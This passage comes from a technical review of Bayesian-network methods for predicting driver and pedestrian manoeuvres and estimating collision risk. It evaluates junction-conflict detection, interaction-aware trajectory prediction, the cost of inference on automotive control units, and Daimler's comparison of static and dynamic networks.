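For the 2013 tests, Lefèvre and colleagues simulated 240 collisions at a crossroads where the side roads had stop signs. In each, a driver either ran the stop sign or stopped and then failed to give way. They also simulated 240 safe runs, in which the cars passed the point where their paths crossed at least 3 seconds apart. The system raised no false alarms and detected every collision at least 0.6 seconds ahead, and 80 per cent of them at least 2 seconds ahead.

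Drivers who ran the stop sign were detected about a second earlier on average than those who had stopped, because they failed to slow down on the approach. Those who had stopped revealed their intention only when they accelerated. All the detections less than 1.5 seconds ahead involved left turns across oncoming traffic, where no line on the road shows where to wait and drivers behave in many different ways.

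The absence of false alarms in 240 runs is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2 per cent. At that upper rate, someone who crosses 20 such junctions a day would get a false alarm about every four days. The 3-second separation also left out the close but harmless passes that are most likely to cause false alarms.

An earlier report by the same team, *Evaluating Risk at Road Intersections by Detecting Conflicting Intentions* (2012), asks what a detection is worth. From 320 simulated collisions, it estimates how many a car could have avoided by coming to a complete stop in the time left. The car brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a system delay of 0.4 seconds, and a driver who has to react to a warning takes another 1.4 seconds. (The printed formula adds the driver's delay to automatic braking instead, presumably because its two labels are swapped.)

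| Violation | Brake the offending car | Warn the offending driver | Brake the car with priority | Warn the driver with priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the stop sign | 88.4% | 53.2% | 75.2% | 20.7% |
| Stopped, then failed to give way | 98.2% | 54.3% | 30.3% | 3.0% |

The offending car is usually slower than the car with priority, so it can stop sooner. Automatic braking, including the system delay, takes 1.0 second to stop a car at 15 km/h and 2.4 seconds at 50 km/h. An ego vehicle with priority can only brake itself, so it usually needs the longer time. When a driver who has stopped pulls out in front of it, its automatic braking would prevent fewer than a third of the collisions. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because slowing down without stopping sometimes gives the other car time to clear the junction.

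The field trials took place at a T-junction with a give-way line. Two passenger cars sent each other their positions and speeds by radio ten times a second, with a typical position error of one or two metres. Six drivers took turns, and those in the offending car carried out manoeuvres they felt were dangerous. In 60 of the 90 dangerous runs the warning went to the driver with priority, and in the other 30 it went to the offending driver. The warned driver braked in time in all 90. Another 20 runs were safe and produced no false alarms.

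Lefèvre and colleagues attribute the difference between the perfect record on the road and the 3 per cent in the simulation to speed and reaction time. In the road trials, the drivers with priority were told to stay below 40 km/h and were ready to brake as soon as a warning came. In the simulation, some cars exceeded the speed limit and their drivers had average reaction times. The road trials therefore show that the system works in real time with real position errors, but not that it would save inattentive drivers. They also do not settle the false-alarm rate, since 20 runs without a false alarm are compatible with a rate of up to 14 per cent. Both cars reported their own positions, so neither had to detect the other with a camera or radar.

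### Is danger the same as breaking the rules?

The 2012 report justifies its approach with accident statistics that attribute 89 per cent of junction accidents to driver error. Driver error covers more than breaking rules, but many errors have the same visible result as a broken rule. A driver who misjudges an approaching car's speed and one who doesn't care about priority both pull out when they should wait, and the model can detect either.

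The expected manoeuvre also depends partly on how drivers typically behave, not only on traffic law. Lefèvre and colleagues point out that French law tells drivers to give way and make sure there is no danger, but gives no formula for a sufficient gap. The model uses the gaps that drivers typically accept. This makes it more realistic, but it also means that a risky habit counts as normal if enough drivers share it.

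*Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) raises two problems for any rule-based model. Drivers do not strictly obey the rules, and the rules often do not specify what to do. In congested traffic, the law forbids a driver changing lanes from hitting anyone, but it doesn't specify who should make room. The rules are similarly incomplete for a cut-in on a motorway. A designer could define an expected manoeuvre, such as staying in lane if the gap is too short, but would have to base it on studies of drivers because no stop line or priority sign determines it.

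Breaking a rule is not always dangerous. The probability that a driver ought to stop at a stop sign is 1 whether or not anyone is coming, so a driver who rolls through an empty junction is given as high a risk as one who rolls out in front of a lorry. The 2014 survey defends this broader concept of risk on the grounds that unexpected behaviour strains other drivers even without a collision. That may be a reason to warn those drivers, but emergency braking needs the probability of a collision, which the mismatch alone does not provide.

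The junction model also misses some hazards entirely. By design, it excludes sideways errors such as dangerous lane changes, so it would not detect the drifting car in the motorway example. A driver with priority who stops for no reason can cause a rear-end crash, but the alarm rule covers only drivers who go when they should stop. The model also has no variables for debris on the road or for a pedestrian who steps out.

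### Drivers with a mistaken picture of the road

Hamlet and Crane's model distinguishes a driver who ignores the ego vehicle from one who has not seen it, which the intention-and-expectation model does not. It can do so because the other driver's actions depend on where that driver thinks the ego vehicle is. This belief starts out empty and stays empty while a building or another vehicle blocks the view. Otherwise, the driver has a 5 per cent chance of noticing the ego vehicle in each tenth of a second, so the chance of having noticed it is 40 per cent after one second and 79 per cent after three.

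This lets the filter use inaction as evidence. A driver who wants to turn left and thinks the road is clear would already have moved, so each moment of waiting makes it more likely that the driver has seen the ego vehicle. If the other car starts to move, the filter can infer that the driver thinks the road is clear, and the system can brake before that car reaches the ego vehicle's lane.

In the T-junction simulation, the ego vehicle braked early enough to avoid a collision in 98 per cent of dangerous runs, with 9 collisions in 417 runs. A simpler system that braked only when part of the other car had entered the ego vehicle's lane avoided a collision in 47 per cent, with 213 collisions in 404 runs. This shows the value of braking before the lane is blocked, but a system that reacted to the other car's first movement would have been a stronger baseline.

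The assumption about noticing is also too optimistic for some drivers. In the model, the driver has a new chance to notice the ego vehicle every tenth of a second. But if a windscreen pillar hides the ego vehicle, it may stay hidden for several seconds, and a driver who has looked once may not look again. In such cases, waiting is weaker evidence that the driver has seen the ego vehicle than the model assumes.

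### Who goes first?

Some decisions, such as planning an automated car's path through a junction, require predicting the trajectories of other cars. Schulz and colleagues, from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, predict them with a network that has three layers for each driver. The top layer is the driver's route. The middle layer is whether the driver intends to go before or after each other car where their routes overlap. The bottom layer is the driver's action, given by acceleration and turning rate.

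In the model, a driver's action depends on their own intentions and the current positions of all the cars, but not directly on what other drivers are doing at the same instant. This avoids cycles in the graph and lets the software move each car forward separately. The cars still influence each other because each move changes the positions that other drivers respond to in the next step. To limit computation, the software simulates one future for each combination of routes and passing orders and weights it by that combination's probability.

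In one simulated scene, a driver who wants to turn left waits for a car with priority. A simpler model that has the same map but leaves out other cars infers a right turn from the low speed, because the right turn has the tightest curve. The full model gives a right turn a low probability, because that route was free and the driver could have gone. It gives equal probabilities to turning left and going straight on, both of which were blocked. In a real recording, a car slows down behind another that has to give way. The simpler model again infers a right turn, while the full model correctly gives all three routes equal probabilities until the car in front has gone.

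Schulz and colleagues also compared the models on five real scenes with 15 vehicles, at two crossroads, two T-junctions and a roundabout. The full model predicted positions best, but on average it was only slightly better than the simpler one, because the cars were not interacting most of the time. Averages over ordinary traffic can therefore hide a model's main advantage, but scenes chosen for their interactions are poor evidence of how often a driver would benefit.

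Computing time is a more serious obstacle, because the unoptimised program could not keep up with real time. With three cars and three routes each, it took about 0.3 seconds to compute a step covering 0.2 seconds of traffic. In the model, drivers with priority are also unaffected by the cars that must give way to them, which leaves out drivers who slow down to let someone in.

Some interaction-aware networks use hand-written rules for acceleration. In *Learning-enabled multi-modal motion prediction in urban environments*, Trentin, Ma and colleagues (2023) replaced the rules in one such network with a learned model because it adapts better to different driving styles and situations. The model generates a range of likely accelerations for each context.

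### A pedestrian at the kerb

Pedestrians can stop within a step, so their past movement is a poor guide to where they will be a second later. Someone walking towards the kerb at 1.4 metres per second may be in front of the car a second later, or may have stopped on the pavement. A common way to represent this is a switching linear dynamical system, which has a simple motion model for walking, another for standing, and a hidden variable that selects one of them. Kooij, Flohr and colleagues (2019) argue in *Context-based path prediction for targets with switching dynamics* that such a system cannot predict when the switch will occur.

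*Context-based Pedestrian Path Prediction* (Kooij, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) adds three hidden variables to help predict a pedestrian's path. The first is whether the pedestrian is aware of the car, which the system judges from head direction. The second is how critical the situation is, judged from how close the car and the pedestrian would come if both kept moving as they are. The third is where the pedestrian is in relation to the kerb, since people usually stop there.

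Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a car is close and a pedestrian has reached the kerb. The pedestrian will stop with probability 0.9 if they have seen the car and 0.1 if they have not. If their head is turned towards the car, they have seen it with probability 0.8, so the probability of stopping is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If their head is turned away, they have seen it with probability 0.2, and the probability of stopping falls to 0.26. A model based on movement alone could not distinguish the two cases, because the walking speed is the same in both.

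Head direction is an imperfect sign of awareness, because people can look towards a car without noticing it, or notice it and expect it to brake. According to the survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019), a 2016 extension of the model includes the ego vehicle's behaviour, with one motion model for driving on and another for braking. This matters because a pedestrian who sees a car slow down has less reason to stop.

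### Risk from the surrounding traffic

All these models describe individual road users, but the state of the traffic on a stretch of road also affects the chance of a crash. In *A new integrated collision risk assessment methodology for autonomous vehicles* (Katrakazas, Quddus and Chen, 2019), a machine-learning classifier estimates from traffic data whether conditions on the road are prone to collisions. A dynamic Bayesian network combines this estimate with the risk from individual vehicles.

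The road-level estimate can provide a better starting probability. In the earlier example of a detector for rare hazards, an alarm had a 0.94 per cent chance of being genuine. If traffic conditions tripled the share of hazardous windows, the same alarm would have a 2.8 per cent chance of being genuine, well above the 1 per cent threshold for acting.

Katrakazas and colleagues report an improvement of up to 10 per cent over the vehicle-level model when conditions are prone to collisions. The average benefit over a whole drive is probably smaller, because that figure is a best case under selected conditions. The method may also count the same evidence twice. If traffic ahead is braking, the classifier may label the conditions dangerous while the car's own sensors detect the same braking as a threat from individual vehicles.

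Over longer periods, a dynamic Bayesian network can show where and when crashes become more likely. *Relationship analysis between traffic status, risky driving behaviors, and crash probability* (Su, 2026) used such a network, with in-vehicle navigation data from the 30 minutes before crashes, to relate traffic conditions and risky driving to crash probability on upstream, middle and downstream road segments. Changes on the downstream segment were associated with higher crash probabilities, and the probability was also higher in two time slices.

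These associations do not show that the changes caused the crashes. They are measured over minutes, whereas the ego vehicle in the motorway example has about 3 seconds to respond to a cut-in. The network does not control a car. Su proposes using the results for roadside message signs, speed control and warnings to drivers, all of which can take effect well before any particular car is in danger.

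## Can inference run fast enough in a car?

Filtering a single yes-or-no intention takes a few multiplications per reading, which any computer in a car can manage. Inference becomes difficult when many variables depend on one another and the computer is small. In 2014, Weidl and colleagues adapted their network for a control unit that ran several applications in a 20-millisecond cycle, with only 0.15 milliseconds allotted to manoeuvre recognition.

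### Why the cost grows

To get from one time slice to the next, exact filtering needs the joint distribution over all variables with arrows into the next slice. For $n$ such variables with $k$ values each, a table of this distribution has $k^n$ entries.

| Linked variables | 2 values each | 4 values each | 32 values each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 34 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
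| 20 | 1.0 million | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Daimler's application could use 250 kilobytes of working memory, which holds 62,500 four-byte numbers. That is enough to store one number for every combination of values of 15 yes-or-no variables. Daimler's original nodes had 32 intervals each, and the same memory could hold the combinations for only three of them.

The calculation can grow even faster than the table. If every variable depends on all the others, the prediction step has to combine each old state with each new one, which takes about $k^{2n}$ multiplications, or a million for ten yes-or-no variables. Murphy shows that if each variable depends only on its own past, handling the variables one at a time reduces this to about $nk^{n+1}$, or 20,000.

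A network with few arrows can still need the large table, because only independent variables can each have a small table of their own, and variables that start out independent can become dependent over time. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013; first presented in 1998) gives an example in which the variables start out independent and each affects only a few others, yet by the third slice they all depend on one another. With one observed variable added, this takes only two slices.

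The same happens to three cars in a queue. The first car's braking affects the second car one step later, and the second car's braking affects the third one step after that, so the speeds of the first and third cars become dependent although no arrow joins them directly. A sensor reading that depends on two cars can also make their speeds dependent. If a sensor measures only the gap between two cars and the gap is shorter than expected, either the front car has slowed down or the rear one has sped up, so evidence for one explanation lowers the probability of the other.

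### Exact methods

The junction tree method puts the variables into overlapping groups, called cliques, so that all the variables in any one probability table appear together in at least one clique. The algorithm sums out the variables that a clique doesn't share with its neighbour, then passes the resulting table to that neighbour. The size of the largest clique largely determines the amount of computation, and it depends on the order in which the algorithm sums out the variables. Finding the best order is extremely hard for large networks, but simple rules of thumb often do well. Engineers can search for a good order before the car is built, since the graph is the same at every time step.

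Murphy's interface algorithm builds one junction tree for a single time slice and reuses it for the whole drive. It carries forward only the variables that have arrows into the next slice. The network from the BATmobile, the simulated automated taxi, has 18 hidden variables per slice, and 10 of them have such arrows. If all were yes-or-no variables, the table carried forward would have 1,024 entries instead of 262,144. The work within each slice can still be much larger. Murphy shows that it lies between $k^{I+1}$ and $k^{I+D}$, where $I$ is the number of variables with arrows into the next slice, $D$ is the number of hidden variables, and $k$ is the number of values each variable can take. For this network with yes-or-no variables, the range is 2,048 to 268 million.

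Some hidden facts, such as whether a camera is misaligned, stay the same for a whole drive. *Real-Time Inference with Large-Scale Temporal Bayes Nets* (Takikawa, D'Ambrosio and Wright, 2013; first presented in 2002) uses such facts to split the large table without losing accuracy. If two changing variables are linked only through a fixed fact, they are independent once that fact is known, so each can have its own table for every value of the fact.

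The test network, which detected attacks on computer systems, had 792 variables, 36 of which linked one time slice to the next. Even if each of those 36 had only two possible values, a single table covering them all would have had 69 billion entries. The method replaced it with 15 tables, the largest of which had 1.26 million entries. A 1.5 GHz desktop processor ran two updates a second.

One update and one query together took 21 million multiplications. At a billion multiplications a second, a processor would need 21 milliseconds, or 140 times Daimler's limit. The program also stored 20.8 million intermediate and final results, which take up 83 megabytes at four bytes each. Exact inference can therefore work for surprisingly large networks, but not on a control unit like Daimler's.

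Continuous variables require less computation if all relations are linear and Gaussian. For 20 variables, a Kalman filter stores 20 means and 210 variances and covariances. Adding a discrete switch, such as whether a pedestrian is walking or standing, removes this advantage, because every possible history of the switch produces its own Gaussian. With two motion models and ten updates a second, there are 1,024 Gaussians after one second and more than a million after two.

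The usual remedy is to merge the Gaussians after every step, leaving one for each current value of the switch. Each merged Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the mixture it replaces. When a car swerves around debris, however, the merged Gaussian can be centred between two possible positions, where the car almost certainly is not.

### Ignoring weak dependences

Boyen and Koller replace the large joint table with separate tables for groups of variables. At each step, their method updates the belief exactly, calculates the distribution within each group, and discards the dependencies between groups. Ten yes-or-no variables split into two groups of five need 64 numbers instead of 1,024.

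The approximation can be very inaccurate when a decision depends on variables in different groups. In the stop-sign example, using separate groups would always give a probability of 0.30 that the driver is unaware and turns left, although the true value could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

Boyen and Koller tested the method on the BATmobile network, whose belief state has ten variables in two weakly linked halves. A step took 0.11 seconds instead of 1.72. They measured the error as relative entropy:

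$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $p$ is the exact belief and $q$ the approximation, and the result is zero if they are identical. In a typical run the error averaged 0.0007 and peaked at 0.065. The choice of groups mattered a great deal:

| Groups | Speed-up | Average error over eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of five variables | 15-fold | 0.0006 |
| The same halves, split further | 20-fold | 0.015 |
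| Three groups that ignore the network's structure | 20-fold | 0.13 |

The smaller groups gained little speed and made the error at least 25 times as large.

Repeated approximation could in principle make the errors accumulate without limit. Boyen and Koller prove that it does not, because random transitions make any two beliefs more alike. How quickly this happens depends on the mixing rate $\gamma$, the smallest overlap between the predictions from any two starting states:

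$$\gamma=\min_{i,j}\sum_s \min\left[P(s\mid i),\,P(s\mid j)\right]$$

In the worked example, where a cut-in continues with probability 0.95 and begins with probability 0.02, the two predictions overlap by 0.02 for cutting in and 0.05 for lane keeping, so $\gamma$ is 0.07. Each transition then removes at least 7 per cent of the old error. If each approximation adds at most $\varepsilon$, the expected error is at most $\varepsilon/\gamma$, or about 14$\varepsilon$. The strongly persistent transition model is the least affected by a stray reading, but its $\gamma$ is only 0.012, so old approximation errors fade most slowly and the limit rises to about 83$\varepsilon$.

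The guarantee is much weaker for a large network than for a single variable, which needs no approximation. For the BATmobile network split into two halves, Boyen and Koller calculate a guaranteed rate of 0.00000004, which limits the error to 25 million times $\varepsilon$. The errors they measured were far smaller, but they used simulated readings generated by the network itself.

### Why a small average error can hide a missed hazard

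The limit applies to the average error over all possible series of readings, weighted by their probability under the model. Boyen and Koller acknowledge that the error after a very unlikely series might be quite large. The readings just before a crash are likely to form such a series.

Suppose a hazard is certain given the readings, but the approximation puts its probability at 0.7 per cent. The relative entropy is then $\ln(1/0.007)$, or about 5. If this happens in one series in 10,000, it adds only 0.0005 to the average error, which was 0.0007 in the BATmobile test. Yet a car that brakes only when the probability of a hazard reaches 1 per cent would fail to brake. Boyen and Koller's test run of 1,000 steps would probably not contain such a case.

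Old errors shrink again after an unlikely series of observations, but a car 3 seconds from a collision may not have time to wait for this.

### Working with samples

A particle filter represents the belief state as a set of particles, each a complete guess about the situation. At each step, it moves every particle at random according to the transition model and weights it by the probability of the new reading given that particle. From time to time it draws a new set, in which heavily weighted particles appear several times and light ones tend to disappear. The method works with almost any kind of distribution, and its computing time grows in proportion to the number of particles.

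A particle filter's error is random and shrinks slowly, since halving it takes four times as many particles. The particles may miss a rare hazard entirely. If a hazard has a probability of 0.1 per cent, there is a 67 per cent chance that none of 400 independent samples includes it. A sensor reading only changes the weights of existing particles, so even strong evidence cannot raise the probability of a hazard that no particle represents.

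In the version of the cut-in model where a cut-in begins with a probability of about 0.0003 per step, a filter with 400 particles takes about nine steps on average before any particle begins one. At ten steps a second, the filter could fail to respond to clear sideways movement for 0.9 seconds, while the gap in the motorway example shrinks by more than 7 metres. An exact filter would respond to the first reading.

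Thrun, Langford and Verma, in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, deal with this by drawing particles in proportion to both the probability of a state and the harm that losing track of it would cause. They tuned the harm values by hand. In a simulation of a robotic vehicle with two wheel faults, the ordinary filter still made errors with 100,000 particles, while the risk-sensitive filter's error was practically zero with 1,000. In another test, based on data from a care home, a robot had to recover after being moved undetected. It entered forbidden areas 57 times on average with the risk-sensitive filter and 96 times with the ordinary one, with almost the same amount of computation.

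Risk-sensitive particle filters deliberately overrepresent dangerous states, so the software has to divide each particle's weight by the risk factor before a braking rule compares the hazard's probability with a threshold based on losses. Otherwise it would count the loss from a crash twice and brake too often.

According to Murphy, Boyen and Koller's method of separate groups works best when sensors are precise and transitions are very random, because old errors then hardly matter. An ordinary particle filter does worst under these conditions, because it spreads its particles widely before it uses the sensor reading, and a precise reading then rules out nearly all of them.

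A Rao-Blackwellised particle filter samples some variables and solves the rest exactly. For a pedestrian, each particle could contain a sampled history of walking and standing, plus a Kalman filter for position and speed. The filter then needs fewer particles, because they don't have to cover every possible position. Sampling error remains in the discrete variable, here walking or standing, and models usually represent a rare fault or a sudden decision to step out with that kind of variable. If it has only a few values, the filter can compare all of them with the new reading before it samples. The filter is then more likely to sample an unlikely value that the reading supports, but it may still miss it.

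### Fitting the network into a control unit

Weidl and colleagues started with a static network that used 5.9 megabytes of working memory and took up to 3 milliseconds for one pair of vehicles on a Linux computer with an Intel i7 processor, which was much more powerful than the intended control unit. They had to fit the network within 250 kilobytes of working memory, 400 kilobytes of permanent memory and 0.15 milliseconds, while keeping recognition about as accurate as before.

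They made several changes:

- Gaussian nodes replaced the tables for measured values. With 32 true intervals, 32 measured intervals and four noise levels, such a table would have 4,096 entries, while a Gaussian needs only a mean for each true interval and the current variance.
- Function nodes replaced the large tables behind the S-shaped curves.
- Halving the number of intervals from 32 to 16 cuts a table for two such variables to a quarter, and one for three variables to an eighth.
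- Splitting the network let the program process similar fragments one after another in the same memory. Each fragment passes its probability to the next one as likelihood evidence, so the uncertainty isn't lost, as it would be with a yes-or-no answer.

The program also generated its probability tables from formulas instead of storing them, which reduced permanent memory from 783 to 566 kilobytes. The other changes brought permanent memory below the 400-kilobyte limit.

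| Version | Working memory | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9 MB | 1.27 ms | 3.00 ms |
| Gaussian and function nodes, split network | 308 kB | 0.94 ms | 2.00 ms |
| The same with 16 intervals | 176 kB | 0.72 ms | 3.05 ms |
| 16 intervals, without function nodes | 308 kB | 1.02 ms | 1.42 ms |
| Target | 250 kB | | 0.15 ms |

The smallest version used 97 per cent less memory than the original and was 43 per cent faster on average, but its maximum inference time was slightly longer than the original's and 20 times the target. The version with the lowest maximum time needed too much memory, so no version met both limits. Weidl and colleagues preferred the smallest one as a compromise. They warn that the times depend on the hardware and software, so the comparison between versions is more informative than the absolute figures. Operating system interruptions could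 explain some of the longest times, but a system in a car has to allow for them too.

### The price of adding time

All of these figures are for a static network. For the fragment that judges a car's sideways movement, Weidl and colleagues also calculated how the clique tables grow when the network keeps several slices in memory:

| Version of the fragment | 1 slice | 3 slices | 10 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
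| Original intervals | 101,880 bytes | 305,640 bytes | 1,018,800 bytes |
| With function nodes | 73,980 bytes | 274,140 bytes | 974,700 bytes |
| With Gaussian nodes | 60,120 bytes | 180,360 bytes | 601,200 bytes |
| With 16 intervals | 33,280 bytes | 99,840 bytes | 332,800 bytes |

Memory use grows in proportion to the number of slices, far more slowly than it grows with linked variables. But ten slices of this one fragment still need four times the working memory allowed for the whole application. Function nodes save 27 per cent with one slice but only 4 per cent with ten, because they don't change the links between slices. Using fewer intervals shrinks those links and saves about two thirds in every column. At the same rate of growth, the 15-slice window that Talluri and colleagues used in simulation would need 1.5 megabytes for the original fragment. Carrying forward only the belief state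 avoids this growth.

By 2016, the dynamic network was running in the Daimler prototype. Weidl and colleagues report an average of 6.74 milliseconds per inference, compared with 1.60 milliseconds for the original static network. Processing the fragments in parallel reduced the dynamic network's time to 4.06 milliseconds, which was 27 times the target. The free-space fragments were still static, so a fully dynamic network would have taken longer.

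*Early and accurate recognition of highway traffic maneuvers considering real world application*, a later article by Weidl, Madsen and colleagues, reports a computation time of 0.15 milliseconds for a parallel version of the split network. This is a large improvement, but it meets the original requirement only if that is the longest time on the control unit and not a typical one.

### What newer hardware changes

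A processor 27 times as fast would have made Daimler's average inference time short enough. The same speedup would help much less in a network with many linked variables. A computer with 1,000 times the speed and memory could handle only ten more yes-or-no variables in the joint table, or two more variables with 32 intervals each.

Driving software can also have more time per decision than Daimler's did. Li Auto's emergency-braking network produces 20 risk scores a second, which allows up to 50 milliseconds for each. The Daimler network's average of 4.06 milliseconds would use 8 per cent of that.

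Graphics processors suit particle filters because they can move and weight thousands of particles at the same time. The 2026 simulation of 12,000 emergency stops used a graphics processor for its random trials. Using more particles makes it less likely that a rare hazard has none, but a hazard with a probability of one in a million would still be missing from most sets of 100,000 particles.

Dedicated probabilistic chips can save more time and energy on each operation. One type represents a probability as the share of ones in a stream of random bits. A single logic gate can then multiply two independent probabilities by passing on a one only when both inputs are one. Longer streams give more precise estimates, but estimating a probability of 1 per cent with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 bits, so much of the saving is lost when thresholds for rare hazards require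 this precision. The chips also don't reduce the number of entries in the joint table.

### Why the longest time matters

A single late result does little harm in itself. At the closing speed in the motorway example, the gap shrinks by 2.5 centimetres in 3 milliseconds and by 17 centimetres in a full 20-millisecond cycle. Slow inference is more dangerous if it delays the other applications on the same computer, or if many results in a row are late.

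Slow cycles are also likely to coincide with difficult traffic, because the Daimler method analyses vehicles in pairs. Four vehicles form six pairs, and six vehicles form fifteen. Fifteen pairs processed one after another would take 11 milliseconds at the average of 0.72 milliseconds each. Seven pairs would exceed the cycle if each took 3.05 milliseconds. A system could therefore have a low average time in a test on a quiet road but fall behind in dense traffic.

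Takikawa and colleagues make the program's running time more predictable by calculating everything that does not depend on new readings in advance. They also reserve all memory at the start, because requesting it during a run can take an unpredictable amount of time. The program then performs the same multiplications at every step, whatever the readings are. A particle filter can similarly use a fixed number of particles. If an update is still late, the car can run only the prediction step and use the reading in the next cycle, provided the software records when the sensor took it.

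## Does adding time make manoeuvre recognition earlier?

Daimler and the software company HUGIN Expert compared a dynamic network with static ones on recordings from real motorways. In their 2016 results, the dynamic network gave no more warning of manoeuvres on average than the static networks did. Earlier recognition is the main argument for using a dynamic network in a car, even though it takes longer to compute than a static one.

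### From sensor values to a pair of vehicles

Weidl and colleagues gave all their networks the same layered structure. The bottom layer holds the sensor values and their noise. The next layer turns them into hypotheses about one car and one lane marking: whether the car's sideways position and speed suggest that it is leaving its lane, whether its recent path looks like the start of a lane change, and whether it has space to move into. The third layer uses these to calculate the probability that the car will cross the marking, separately for left and right. The top layers classify each car as going left, right or straight on, and then compare two cars.

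Two cars with three possible movements each give nine combinations, or 27 when the other car's position (left, right or in front) is included. The group reduced these to six manoeuvres. In four of them, one of the cars cuts in front of the other or moves out from in front of it. In the remaining two, neither car changes lane, and the ego vehicle follows either the other car or just its lane. In the motorway example, the other car is on the right and moving left while the ego vehicle goes straight on, so the top layer classifies the manoeuvre as a cut-in.

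The 2016 versions also use information about the road. A car in the leftmost lane cannot change to the left, however quickly it is catching up with the vehicle in front, so a solid marking on that side rules out the manoeuvre. Using this information alone reduced the original static network's false alarms from 11 to 7.

### The 2016 comparison

The test used 336 sequences from ordinary motorway traffic, 236 with a lane change and 100 without. Lead time is the time from when the network recognises a manoeuvre, at the usual 65 per cent threshold, to when the middle of the car's front bumper crosses the lane marking. Recall is the share of real lane changes that the network recognised.

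| Network | Uses recent path | Uses vehicle ahead | Recognised, of 236 | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original static | Yes | No | 231 | 7 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 1.11 s |
| Static, corresponding fragments | No | Yes | 222 | 13 | 94.5% | 94.1% | 1.11 s |
| The same with recent path | Yes | Yes | 230 | 16 | 93.5% | 97.5% | 1.18 s |
| Dynamic | No | Yes | 226 | 19 | 92.2% | 95.8% | 1.11 s |

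The original network had higher precision and recall than the dynamic one, but the two differ in more than their treatment of time. The fairest comparison is with the static network in the second row, which is built from fragments corresponding to those in the dynamic network. Adding time raised recall from 94.1 to 95.8 per cent, lowered precision from 94.5 to 92.2 per cent and left the lead time unchanged.

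These differences come from four more recognised lane changes and six more false alarms. Even if the dynamic network recognised every lane change that the static one did plus four others, a four-to-nil split in either direction would happen by chance one time in eight. The test therefore cannot rule out a small benefit or a small loss.

All four extra recognitions were of cars moving out from in front of the ego vehicle. For cars cutting in, which matter most for braking, the dynamic and static networks each recognised 23 out of 29, with average lead times of 0.89 and 0.90 seconds respectively. The original network recognised 25, about a tenth of a second earlier.

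The overall recall figures also overstate how well the networks recognise other cars' lane changes, because the ego vehicle made 124 of the 236 lane changes. The dynamic network recognised 123 of those 124. For lane changes by other cars, its recall was 92.0 per cent, compared with 88.4 per cent for the corresponding static network and 95.5 per cent for the original.

### Where six seconds of warning came from

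The dynamic network's best case in the 2016 test was far better than the averages. Only 36 sequences had a lead time of 1.5 seconds or more. In the best case, the network recognised a cut-in 6.72 seconds before the car crossed the marking, 5.88 seconds earlier than the original network did. In two other cases, it recognised a car moving out 4.62 and 3.24 seconds ahead.

The early recognitions came from a new cue, which is that the car is catching up with a slower vehicle in its own lane. This gives the driver a reason to change lanes before any sideways movement begins. The original network has no fragment for this cue, so it could recognise the manoeuvre only once the car moved towards the marking. The static network with corresponding fragments does have one, and its average lead time was the same as the dynamic network's. The long lead times are therefore evidence that the cue is useful,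 and they reveal little about the value of time slices.

Weidl times the two kinds of evidence separately in recordings from later drives. In one recording, evidence from the slower vehicle ahead suggested a lane change 6.12 seconds before the sideways movement did, and the movement gave only 0.6 seconds of warning before the crossing. In another, where the ego vehicle changed lanes, the figures were 7.02 and 0.9 seconds.

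A reason to change lanes is weaker evidence than the start of a lane change, though. A driver may stay behind a lorry for minutes, or brake and decide not to overtake. If the driver in the first recording had waited another half minute, the same early recognition would have looked like a false alarm. Such a cue could justify leaving a little more room, but hardly emergency braking.

### Why the time slices added so little

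The static networks already had access to the past through their inputs. A Kalman filter had smoothed the sensor readings, so a single lateral speed already summarised many earlier measurements. The recent-path hypothesis draws on the past even more directly. Kasper and colleagues calculate it by fitting a standard lane-change curve to the car's last few positions:

$$y=y_0+(y_1-y_0)(3u^2-2u^3)$$

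Here $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the sideways positions before and after the lane change, and $u$ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Adding this hypothesis to the static network raised recall by 3.4 percentage points and lead time by 0.07 seconds, more than the dynamic links did. But the hypothesis requires the car's angle in the lane, which is difficult to measure.

The same curve shows why movement alone cannot give much more warning. Suppose a car takes 5 seconds to move 3.5 metres sideways at a constant forward speed and crosses the marking halfway through.

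| Time before crossing | Sideways distance covered | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 0 m | 0 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 0.10 m | 0.38 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 0.36 m | 0.67 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 0.76 m | 0.88 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.23 m | 1.01 m/s |

Two seconds before the crossing, the car has moved 10 centimetres sideways, well within ordinary wandering. A one-degree error in the lane angle could produce the same sideways speed. A better filter might recognise the movement a few tenths of a second sooner, but there is no movement to detect more than 2.5 seconds before the crossing.

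Time slices may still make the output steadier, as filtering did for Kılınç and colleagues. Celik, Li and colleagues (2025) compared static and dynamic networks on ship-tracking data in *Data-driven BN and DBN models prediction performance for ship collision risk assessment*, and also found that the dynamic one gave more stable predictions with smoother transitions. A steadier probability could keep a car from repeatedly braking and releasing the brakes, even if the first warning comes no earlier.

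### Learning the parameters and forecasting the trend

In 2016, experts had set the networks' parameters by hand, so the dynamic version may simply have had poor ones. Wang addressed this a year later by learning parameters from about 1,000 recorded manoeuvres. For the links between time slices, the method counts how often a car in one combination of offset and speed moves to each possible state at the next step. After each new observation, it updates the probability of the observed state:

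$$P_{\text{new}}=\frac{Nq+1}{sq+1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of earlier moves to that state, $s$ is the number of moves to any state, and $q$ is a fading factor that reduces the weight of old observations. If 60 of 100 earlier moves led to the state and $q$ is 0.99, one more such move raises the probability from 0.600 to 0.604.

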